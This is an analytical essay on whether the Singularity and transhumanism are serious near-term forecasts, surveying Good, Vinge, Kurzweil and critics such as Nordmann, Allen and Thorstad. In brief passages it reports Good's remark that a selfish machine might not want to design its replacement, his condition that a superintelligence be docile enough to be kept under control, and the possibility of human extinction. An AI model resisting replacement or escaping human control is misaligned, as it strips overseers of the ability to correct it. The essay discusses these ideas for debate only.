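# The Singularity and Transhumanism: Near-Term Prospects or Speculation Without Milestones?

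## What the Singularity and transhumanism predict

The Singularity is a predicted period in which technology, driven by machine intelligence, changes so fast that people can no longer foresee or control what follows. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to exceed present human limits of lifespan, ability and body. Many people accept both, and popular accounts often conflate them. But the Singularity is a forecast about how machines will change history, while transhumanism combines a forecast with a moral position, and a person can accept either without the other.

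The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is undefined, such as x = 0 for 1/x. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to human history in a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, recalling a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and adds that von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, not machines cleverer than people. Later writers used the word for various more specific mechanisms. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a history of the debate, Fisher and Severini (2025) cite a count of nine overlapping theories. The three most important involve machines that improve themselves, a point beyond which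 prediction fails, and a general acceleration of technology.

### A machine that designs better machines

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the first of these mechanisms. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, mainly wanted to explain how groups of brain cells might carry thought, and expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The passage that people remember is only three sentences long. With one step that Good left unstated (the fourth), it goes like this:

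1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
5. Its successor is a better designer still, and the same reasoning applies again.

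Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge includes that condition when quoting Good. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, both quote the passage without it, which makes the prediction sound more optimistic.

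In a 1959 report, excerpted in Pablo Stafforini's online collection of quotations, Good had already predicted an "explosion" and thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good (1962) added that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

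Researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" for the general process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. "Intelligence explosion" is best kept for the case in which this process speeds up until years of AI progress happen in months or less. Good's steps don't establish an explosion in this sense, because they lead to a series of machines, each better than the last, without specifying how large each gain is or how long it takes.

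Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who defends the idea, fills the gap by comparing the process to nuclear fission. If *k* is the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement triggers, a single improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. With *k* at 0.9, the chain ends after about ten, but with *k* above 1, it keeps growing until it meets some physical limit. Good's premises don't determine the value of *k*. A cleverer designer brings more ability to the next problem, but that problem may also be harder, so a person can accept all five steps and still expect the improvements to die out.

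### A horizon past which prediction fails

Vinge was more interested in what people could know about the loop's results than in the loop itself. In a January 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, excerpted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point that no one can see through, any more than they can see into the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. Vinge was complaining partly as a novelist, since anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. In a 2001 interview, also in the SF Dictionary entry, Vinge said people could not see past the turning point because after it "the creative impetus would not be from us".

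Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, defined the Singularity more fully as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. In his analogy, a mind that ran such experiments much faster still would be roughly as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals, so people could no more forecast what it would do than an animal could have forecast the industrial revolution.

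Vinge did not tie the prediction to AI alone. The essay lists several ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

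The last two routes aim to enhance humans. Vinge called the network and interface routes "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Some of the projects he suggested were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Others involved brain-computer interfaces, devices that link the brain to a computer by reading signals from it or sending signals into it. Vinge thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but would need "an enormous web of electrodes" in exactly the right places. Contrary to his expectation, AI has since advanced much further than intelligence amplification.

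Yudkowsky argues that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level, so the future after smarter-than-human minds is "absolutely unpredictable". The example supports a weaker claim, because a spectator who cannot guess a single move of a much stronger player can still predict who will win. Vinge's essay also departs from strict unpredictability, describing the later world in some detail, with minds that communicate at very high bandwidth and selves that can copy and merge. It distinguishes "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from a "strong" kind that differs in nature. Vinge suggests that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. A sped-up human would be hard to keep up with but fairly easy to understand, so the claim that all models fail depends on the strong kind.

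Fisher and Severini point out that in the 1983 piece Vinge was surer of the outcome than of the route, writing that the process "cannot yet be predicted" and was in any case "not important". A prediction that could come true by many routes is more robust, because the failure of one does not rule it out. But it is also harder to check against milestones along the way, since no particular failure counts heavily against it.

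### Technology in general, speeding up

In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He argues that technology improves exponentially, by repeated multiplication, while people expect it to improve by repeated addition. He illustrates this with a lake on which lily pads double every few days. The owner leaves when they cover less than 1 per cent of the water and returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered, because seven doublings multiply the pads by 128. Kurzweil calls the exponential improvement of technology the law of accelerating returns.

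The idea is older than computers. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

This version differs mathematically from the others because an exponential curve has no singularity. A quantity that doubles every two years is finite at every date, and its curve has the same shape at every point. The "knee" where growth seems to turn explosive depends on the graph's scale. By contrast, the function 1/x, which Kurzweil uses to explain the word "singularity", grows without limit as x approaches zero. Kurzweil concedes that growth rates stay finite, even when they are themselves growing, and that the apparent rupture is how things will look to "unenhanced biological humanity".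 Dating the Singularity therefore requires something besides the curve, such as an estimate of when machines will overtake the human brain.

That concession changes what the horizon is. Vinge's horizon follows from the presence of a greater mind, whereas Kurzweil's depends on the observer, and in his view people who enhance themselves will keep up. He even claims to see past it already, which is "difficult, although not impossible". His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, makes enhancement part of the definition. There he defines the Singularity as the event in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, merge with AI and gain millions of times their natural computing power.

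Someone who says the Singularity is near may mean that AI will soon redesign itself (Good), that the future will soon become unpredictable (Vinge), or that many technologies are improving quickly (Kurzweil). Yudkowsky argues that the modest forms of these claims support one another while the strong forms conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computing power to predict the year 2099 assumes, contrary to Vinge, that the future stays predictable and, contrary to Good, that smarter-than-human designers will not break the trend. The objection is fair, and the differences also affect what counts as evidence. Cheaper computer chips are direct evidence for Kurzweil's claim but only indirect evidence for Good's, since chips can get cheaper for decades without any machine designing a better one.

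Defining the Singularity by machine intelligence, speed and lost foresight together takes something from each writer. This definition excludes rapid change in consumer technology. It also excludes superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, if society absorbs it at a pace that people can follow and direct. Vinge would set a different boundary, because his 1993 essay treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

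### Transhumanism, from Huxley onwards

The wish to outlive or outgrow the human body is very old. Bostrom begins its history with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who finds a herb of immortality and loses it to a snake. The modern name owes most to the biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, who proposed "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, "man remaining man, but transcending himself". In a passage in Stafforini's collection, Huxley predicted that once enough people believed in transhumanism, humanity would be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's.

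In 1962 Robert Ettinger published *The Prospect of Immortality*, which launched cryonics, the practice of storing the dead at very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can repair and revive them. His *Man into Superman* (1972) discussed possible improvements to the living body. F. M. Esfandiary, who took the name FM-2030 and taught at the New School for Social Research in New York in the 1960s, used "transhuman" to mean a transitional human, someone already on the way to a later form of humanity. His signs of being transhuman included prostheses, in vitro fertilisation, plastic surgery, constant travel and a rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom notes that nobody ever explained why plastic surgery and frequent air travel should bring a person closer to posthumanity.

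The movement took its present shape in California. Max More (formerly Max O'Connor) and Tom Morrow started *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, coining "extropy" as an opposite to entropy. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. The Extropians' principles included "boundless expansion" and "self-transformation", and had a libertarian streak that More later toned down. Many people first met transhumanist ideas on the Extropians' mailing list. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to free the movement from a reputation for cultishness. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Because Bostrom co-founded the association, his history of the movement is an insider's account, though not an especially flattering one.

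Three technical hopes recur in these predictions. The first is much longer life, through medicine that slows or reverses ageing. Kurzweil describes the aim as living "as long as we want", which is different from living for ever. The second is to enhance healthy people with drugs, genetic changes or implants, going beyond ordinary medicine's aim of restoring normal function. The third and most radical is whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. In Bostrom's description, researchers would scan a brain in sufficient detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and feeding the slices to automated microscopes. They would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the images, combine it with computational models of each type of neuron, and run the whole structure on a powerful computer. Transhumanists disagree about whether the result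 would be conscious and whether the original person would have survived.

Bostrom also insists that transhumanism "does not depend on the feasibility of such radical technologies". His less radical examples in the same essay include cosmetic surgery, prosthetics, genetic testing of embryos and drugs that improve concentration, all of which people could already get or could expect within a few decades. These examples protect the movement against the charge of pure fantasy. But if a prosthetic leg or an embryo test is enough, transhumanism came true years ago and predicts nothing further. The dispute is over the more ambitious claim that technology can take people far beyond present limits.

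### How the two ideas depend on each other

The Singularity and human enhancement could each help bring about the other. Two of Vinge's routes involve enhanced humans, and Yudkowsky gives an example of an intelligence explosion that involves no AI, in which people with brain-computer interfaces use their added intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. A machine that far surpassed human scientists might in turn solve biological problems that they cannot. Kurzweil relies on both links and makes enhancement an essential part of the Singularity. He predicts that microscopic robots in the body will reverse ageing, that billions more in the brain's capillaries will extend thought, and that machine intelligence will grow inside people until it makes up most of their intelligence.

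Other accounts separate the Singularity from transhumanism easily. If AI systems redesigned themselves and overtook every human institution but left the human body as it was, that would be a Singularity without transhumanism. A Singularity could even end in the physical extinction of the human race, which Vinge thought possible. Transhumanists could also get much of what they want without the world ever becoming hard to predict, if drugs and gene therapies added thirty healthy years to life over a century while AI improved slowly and stayed a tool. Bostrom reports that some transhumanists think a singularity likely, while others think it more probable that AI will never bring any very sudden change.

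The dependence is also lopsided. An intelligence explosion would make longer life and working brain implants more likely, so long as the machines did what people wanted, but a successful drug against ageing would provide almost no evidence about whether machines can improve themselves.

"Near-term" here means within about ten years of December 2026, or roughly until the end of 2036. The latest date Vinge gave for superhuman intelligence, 2030, falls within this period, but Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, falls outside it. A critic who expects no Singularity by 2036 therefore does not contradict Kurzweil, its best-known proponent, on that point.

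A single verdict on the Singularity and transhumanism would mislead. Developers can test a new AI system within days of building it, and soon afterwards find out whether it helps them build the next. Researchers cannot prove within ten years that a treatment adds twenty years to human life, although early signs may make it more or less likely. The transhumanist hopes also need separate assessments, since a good drug against ageing would not show that anyone can scan a brain in enough detail to run it. Transhumanism also raises the question of whether people should exceed their present limits, which forecasts and trials cannot answer, even if trials show that people can.

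## The case that they are speculation without milestones

Critics of the Singularity and transhumanism make four different claims. Some say the goal is impossible, some say it is remote, some say nobody should want it, and some say the prediction has no concrete milestones. A concrete milestone is an observable event, defined in advance, that is much more likely if the prediction is on course than if it is not.

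A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, sees nothing in neuroscience, computation or philosophy that prevents people from building machine minds, but expects it to be harder than many forecasters think. That makes the goal remote, but a remote goal can still have good milestones, and a crewed landing on Mars has dozens. An earthquake, by contrast, may be only hours away without any reliable warning. Most of the best-known criticisms date from before 2025, so the critics had not seen what AI systems can now do, and some of their arguments have held up much better than others.

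### How an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected to a form of argument he found throughout the debate on human enhancement. A speaker begins with a technology that might conceivably arrive ("if"), moves to a consequence that demands attention now ("then"), and ends up treating the technology as a coming fact. Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure was tantamount to murder. But speakers who drop the "if" treat anyone who doubts that research can conquer ageing any time soon as already complicit in murder.

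Forecasters can drop the "if" by extrapolating. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, which recorded that completely immobilised patients could send a computer 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, about four years later. According to the minutes, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 at "a similar rate of progress". Two data points fit almost any curve. A straight line through them reaches about 170 bits per minute in 2020, whereas a rate that multiplies by twenty every four years passes a million. Speech needs several thousand bits per minute, at eight bits per letter, so the forecast depends entirely on which curve the forecaster chooses.

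Nordmann's own, more fundamental objection is that the patients produced each bit by concentrating, and getting faster at that is not a milestone toward a machine that picks up thoughts directly. To build such a machine, scientists would need to know far more about how particular thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain.

Nordmann also accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann thinks this treats a failure to rule something out as a reason to prepare for it. He says that with global warming, people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real. He adds that enthusiasts confuse what the laws of nature permit with what people can build.

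In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Nordmann made the same case against the Singularity and doubted that progress was speeding up at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change. A reader, TomC, replied below the article that a history of accelerating technology is only supporting evidence, and that the real question is whether people can muster enough processing power to produce a self-improving AI. This is a correct defence of Good's version of the Singularity, but it does not help Kurzweil's, which claims that technology in general is accelerating.

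Defenders of speculative ethics answered that if ethicists discuss only what is already happening, science goes ahead without ethical guidance. They also argued that a terrible enough outcome deserves preparation even when it is unlikely. Nordmann could accept this second point and still ask what evidence there is that the outcome could happen.

His argument covers both AI and biology, but it has held up better for biology. His list of premature worries included the prospect that growing machine agency would force changes to criminal law. Companies now sell AI agents that act on their users' behalf, so who is responsible for those actions has become a current question. Indefinite life extension, also on the list, is still hypothetical.

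### Climbing a hill to reach the sky

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, made a related objection in 2012. Calling an early success a "first step" assumes that a path runs from there to the goal. Someone who climbs a hill is higher than before, but should not conclude that more climbing will lead to the sky. Dreyfus took the objection from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had called this assumption the first-step fallacy.

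Dreyfus's main example was the AI of the 1960s, when researchers tried to write down the features, rules and representations that thinking requires. He held that this approach could never have worked. He was largely right, since today's systems learn from data rather than relying on hand-written rules. But he went further and said there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. He also thought that people who long to digitise themselves would do better to face their mortality, and perhaps even enjoy it, which is an argument about what to want that would hold even if uploading worked.

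The AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, had answered two of Dreyfus's earlier papers. He made fun of Dreyfus's claim that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus had taken a risk that the first-step fallacy avoids, because he named a task that engineers could build a machine to perform, and they eventually did.

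The fallacy is a good warning against arguing from early success alone, but it is a weaker objection once people can measure the remaining distance or test for the goal itself. Researchers can now test AI this way by giving it research tasks and checking the results, instead of guessing from a toy program whether a computer could ever help with research, so the claim that there is no progress towards AI is no longer tenable.

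Whole brain emulation is still open to the objection. In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* (2012), Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, reports a remark by the neuroscientist Christof Koch that scientists had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*'s entire nervous system but were still clueless about how the worm "thinks". A wiring diagram looks very much like the first step towards copying a brain, but it was not enough to explain how even a worm thinks.

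### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argue that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Developers could get the software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating an equivalent from scratch. For scientists to understand the brain well enough by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, their progress would have to speed up enormously.

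Allen and Greaves expected the opposite because of what they called the complexity brake, meaning that each advance in understanding the brain exposes more that needs explaining. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Even a complete map would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* includes the example of simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than a full diagram of the bird's anatomy because the diagram leaves out how the parts work together. In an excerpt on the page *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves suppose that the Singularity "might one day occur", but expect it to be "a very long time coming".

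Kurzweil (2011) answered within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since the essay cited only a 2001 article and did not respond to the book's arguments. His best-known argument on this point is that the brain's design is in the genome, which compresses to only about 50 million bytes. He therefore wrote in an earlier post that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears", a claim the science journalist John Horgan quotes in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. Horgan replied that neuroscience and genetics had been uncovering ever deeper complexity, and that ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had gained little from it.

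Kurzweil's figure sets an upper limit on the length of the genetic instructions for a brain, but short instructions can still be very hard to understand, especially when cells, a body and years of experience also shape the result. The genome contains none of a person's memories, so the argument offers no support for copying a particular brain, though engineers who want to build a machine that learns as a brain does can take some encouragement from it.

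The transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2011) offered another reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. That is sometimes true. A sound engineer can record a symphony without knowing harmony, because the microphone captures everything that matters to a listener. But a scan of the structure of Allen and Greaves's bird would not capture everything that matters, and scientists do not yet know how much detail a brain scan would need.

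AI developers mostly avoided this problem by taking the last route that Allen and Greaves listed, building systems from scratch. They trained artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data without a detailed understanding of the brain. The complexity brake has therefore done badly as a forecast about AI. It is much stronger as an argument about biology, because anyone who wants to emulate a brain or reverse ageing has to deal with the complexity of the brain or body itself.

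### Growth that has to keep going

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad concedes much more than the earlier critics. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the claim that self-improving AI will then become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this is improbable at the outset, without claiming that it is physically impossible, and that its defenders therefore need strong evidence.

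Thorstad first shows how much growth the hypothesis needs. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. In one of Bostrom's models, which Thorstad cites, it increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. The growth must also last. In 1960 a well-known model, fitted to the accelerating growth of world population, gave an infinite population by 2026, but near the end of that year the population is a little more than eight billion.

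Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easy ones go first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies vastly increased their research effort as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad allows that AI systems doing research would cope better with a large stock of existing knowledge, which is one cause of the decline. But he thinks the main cause is that the remaining problems are harder, and more intelligent researchers would still face those problems.

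In a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes, Naam quantifies a similar worry by supposing that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. This is too pessimistic even under Naam's assumption, because the team in his example has already built something twice as intelligent as itself. Given that starting point, the same square law makes the successor 41 per cent more intelligent than the AI. Later gains shrink, and the series levels off at about four times the team's intelligence, which is far from infinite but would be enough to transform the world.

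Thorstad's next reason for doubting an intelligence explosion is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If a tenth of a process cannot go any faster, the whole can become at most ten times faster, however much the rest speeds up. Chip factories, mines and power stations all take time to build. The arithmetic is right, but it supports his case less than he suggests. AI research that ran ten times faster would fit ten years of progress into one, which already counts as an intelligence explosion. To rule one out, a critic has to show that particular bottlenecks keep the maximum speedup low.

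Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because whether a gain looks linear or exponential often depends on the scale. Both games use Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

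Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes these measures to offer others that show consistent exponential growth. One candidate now is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes half the time. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. It mostly measures software work and may not be what Thorstad means by intelligence, but it is the kind of evidence he asked for.

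Thorstad is most convincing when he answers the positive arguments for a singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers had claimed that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important, though the difference in intelligence between them was relatively small. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Also, many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing. Bostrom had supposed that computing capacity could keep doubling with roughly constant effort, as he thought the historical record showed, but the eighteenfold fall in research productivity contradicts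 that reading.

Thorstad has a good case that nobody had shown why explosive growth should continue across many orders of magnitude. He has much less to say about a smaller jump, and he concedes that falling research productivity "may not pose a severe threat" to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. People could lose the ability to foresee or steer events well before machines were a thousand times more intelligent than humans. His paper is about AI, but the drug figures are also relevant to the hope of much longer life.

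### Sixty years without an explosion

Under the heading "Sixty Years Without Empirical Validation" in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) argues that by November 2025 nobody had seen the intelligence explosion Good described in 1965. No system had improved itself in a sustained, open-ended way without human direction, and experiments that tried for this produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. Human researchers made every major architectural advance of 2023 to 2025. On El Louadi's figures, annual research spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

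The numerical evidence is weak. No model can score above 100 per cent on MMLU, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit, whatever is happening to the models' abilities. El Louadi also presents a curve of smooth progress with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated it from the growth in training compute rather than plotting test results. The formula he used makes progress smooth, so the curve could hardly have shown a sudden acceleration.

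The historical claim is better, but most of those sixty years are weak evidence, because Good's loop needs a machine that can design machines well, and for nearly all of that time nobody had one. The last year or two matter much more. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. People still supervise that work, so it is not the autonomous self-improvement that El Louadi has in mind. But his verdict of "none observed" no longer fits recursive self-improvement in the broader sense that researchers now use.

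El Louadi also specifies that he had not seen a frontier model propose, validate and deploy a new architecture that its creators did not supply. A sceptic has therefore supplied something close to a concrete milestone, whatever one thinks of his statistics.

### Who benefits from the prophecy

Other critics argue that people believe these predictions because they meet a religious, commercial or political need. In a 2010 Scientific American piece, Horgan calls the Singularity a "cult" and its annual summit "a revival meeting for the faithful". He also points out that Kurzweil had co-founded a company selling longevity supplements, and that Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to establish, charged as much as $25,000 for a course. Horgan says that clever and successful people believe in the Singularity, but that such people also believe in resurrection. In a later Scientific American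 essay, *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, he compares the Singularity to heaven, which also comes in many versions, and admits that at 62 part of him wants to believe in it.

Shermer is suspicious of any prophet who expects the biggest event in history to happen within the prophet's own lifetime, and would like to hear someone predict it for the year 7510. This is a fair reason to trust such forecasts less, since people who hope to be rescued from death have a motive to choose an early date. But sceptics also make bad forecasts. In 2012 Shermer thought AI was "centuries away" from matching human intelligence, which already looks far too long.

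Nordmann has a more interesting explanation, which doesn't depend on faith or greed. He argues that "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". Experts are quick to challenge extravagant claims in their own fields. But in a large interdisciplinary project, the physiologist and the engineer have to trust each other's expertise, and each wants to believe that the combination will achieve something wonderful.

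Later writers put more weight on power. Dejan Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, surveys speculation about AI and argues that vague terms such as "singularity" leave room for unfounded claims that companies profit from. He says that institutes that study the dangers of AI also help the industry by spreading its speculations. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the best-known term in this line of criticism, TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that starts with transhumanism, Extropianism and singularitarianism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that their vision of utopia drives the race to build general AI while existing systems harm people. El Louadi similarly regards talk of superintelligence as a distraction from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

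These arguments apply to both AI and biology, but they are weaker evidence about the future than they seem, because a prediction can be both profitable and true. If Horgan is right that clever people's faith in the Singularity isn't evidence for it, then rich people's greed isn't evidence against it either. Forecasters' motives do affect how much weight a forecast deserves when we have only their word to go on, but they matter much less when outsiders can check the claim.

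The science journalist Adam Becker combines most of these charges in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, an attack on what he sees as Silicon Valley's plans for the future. He attributes these visions to "the leaders of Silicon Valley and their kept futurists", a phrase quoted in *The penalty of Adams*, a long and very hostile review by Milan Ćirković (2026). Becker holds that humanity's greatest problems are social, and that more technology or intelligence is unlikely to solve them. If he is right, the transhumanist programme would be a poor use of effort even if every part of it worked. Ćirković, an astronomer who himself defends transhumanism, answers that Becker's idea of technology is too narrow, because the ways people organise a society are technologies too. He also directs the charge about motives at Becker, noting that Becker acknowledges a grant from a billionaire's foundation.

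Ćirković's main charge is that Becker contradicts himself. Nobody buys insurance against vampires, he says, so a critic cannot call superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy and also demand heavy regulation to stop companies from developing it. The charge is fair if that is why Becker wants regulation. But Ćirković finds the same contradiction in the view that people will never settle space and that trying to do so will drain resources from worthier pursuits. Those two claims are consistent, because a doomed project can still use up a great deal of money. Similarly, a company could gain enormous wealth and influence from the promise of superintelligence without ever building it, and regulators would have good reason to care.

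## The case that they are serious forecasts

The best-known numerical case for the Singularity dates from 2001, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and could profit from it, and it includes formulas that anyone can check.

### From the price of computing to a date

Kurzweil (2001) plotted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* how much computing speed $1,000, in constant dollars, would buy with each of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The points curved upwards on a graph where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

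To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. He then fitted a formula to the curve and extended it to find when $1,000 would buy that much computing, which was about 2023. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of all human brains together, and by about 2059 one cent would. The 2045 date for the Singularity in his 2005 book is based on the same kind of calculation.

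Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing in 2023 depends little on his estimate of the brain's computing power, though that estimate looks like the weakest step. In his formula, a brain a thousand times more powerful than he assumed delays the date by less than nine years. The forecast depends far more on his assumption that doubling times keep shrinking. If the doubling time had gone back to two years after 2000, the date would be about 2046.

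Kurzweil used a model to explain why he expected the doubling times to shrink. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. These assumptions give exponential growth, like compound interest. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises, so doubling times shrink. The formula he printed for this last step is wrong, but the conclusion follows from his assumptions. However, the model makes the growth rate proportional to spending, whereas chip companies, on the figures that Thorstad cites, had to spend vastly more just to keep the rate steady.

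Kurzweil agrees with many critics that exponential growth in any particular technology must end, as it does for rabbits that reach a new continent and then run out of food. But when one kind of computing hardware reached its limits, engineers moved to another, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The four earlier changes are decent evidence that a fifth is possible, though they don't guarantee that it will come on time.

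A more serious objection is that the curve tracks a price. Kurzweil (2006) said he could give figures that were likely to be correct for the cost of a unit of computing in 2010 or of reading one letter of DNA in 2012. Neither figure measures what people will be able to do with the computer or the DNA. Kurzweil had conceded in 2001 that enough hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. Naam adds in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, his debate with Dvorsky, that for a whole class of hard problems, exponentially more computing power brings something like linear progress.

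For AI, price and ability turned out to be more closely linked than this objection suggests. Kurzweil's list of routes to intelligent software included training large neural networks to understand language and then having them read the world's literature. Developers built today's AI in much this way, using enormous amounts of cheap computing. The route he thought most compelling, copying the brain's design from scans, contributed little.

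The objection still fully applies to transhumanism. Reading DNA has become far cheaper, but our ability to slow ageing has not improved to match. The neuroscientist David Linden complained that Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with understanding biology, and cheaper data does not address that criticism.

### Milestones chosen by hand

Kurzweil's law covers much more than computers. He claims that evolution and technology have been speeding up since life began, and that major steps which once took billions of years now take only a few years. He estimates that progress in the twenty-first century will equal roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Progress has no unit, so the evidence for this broader claim consists largely of lists of events that someone has judged important.

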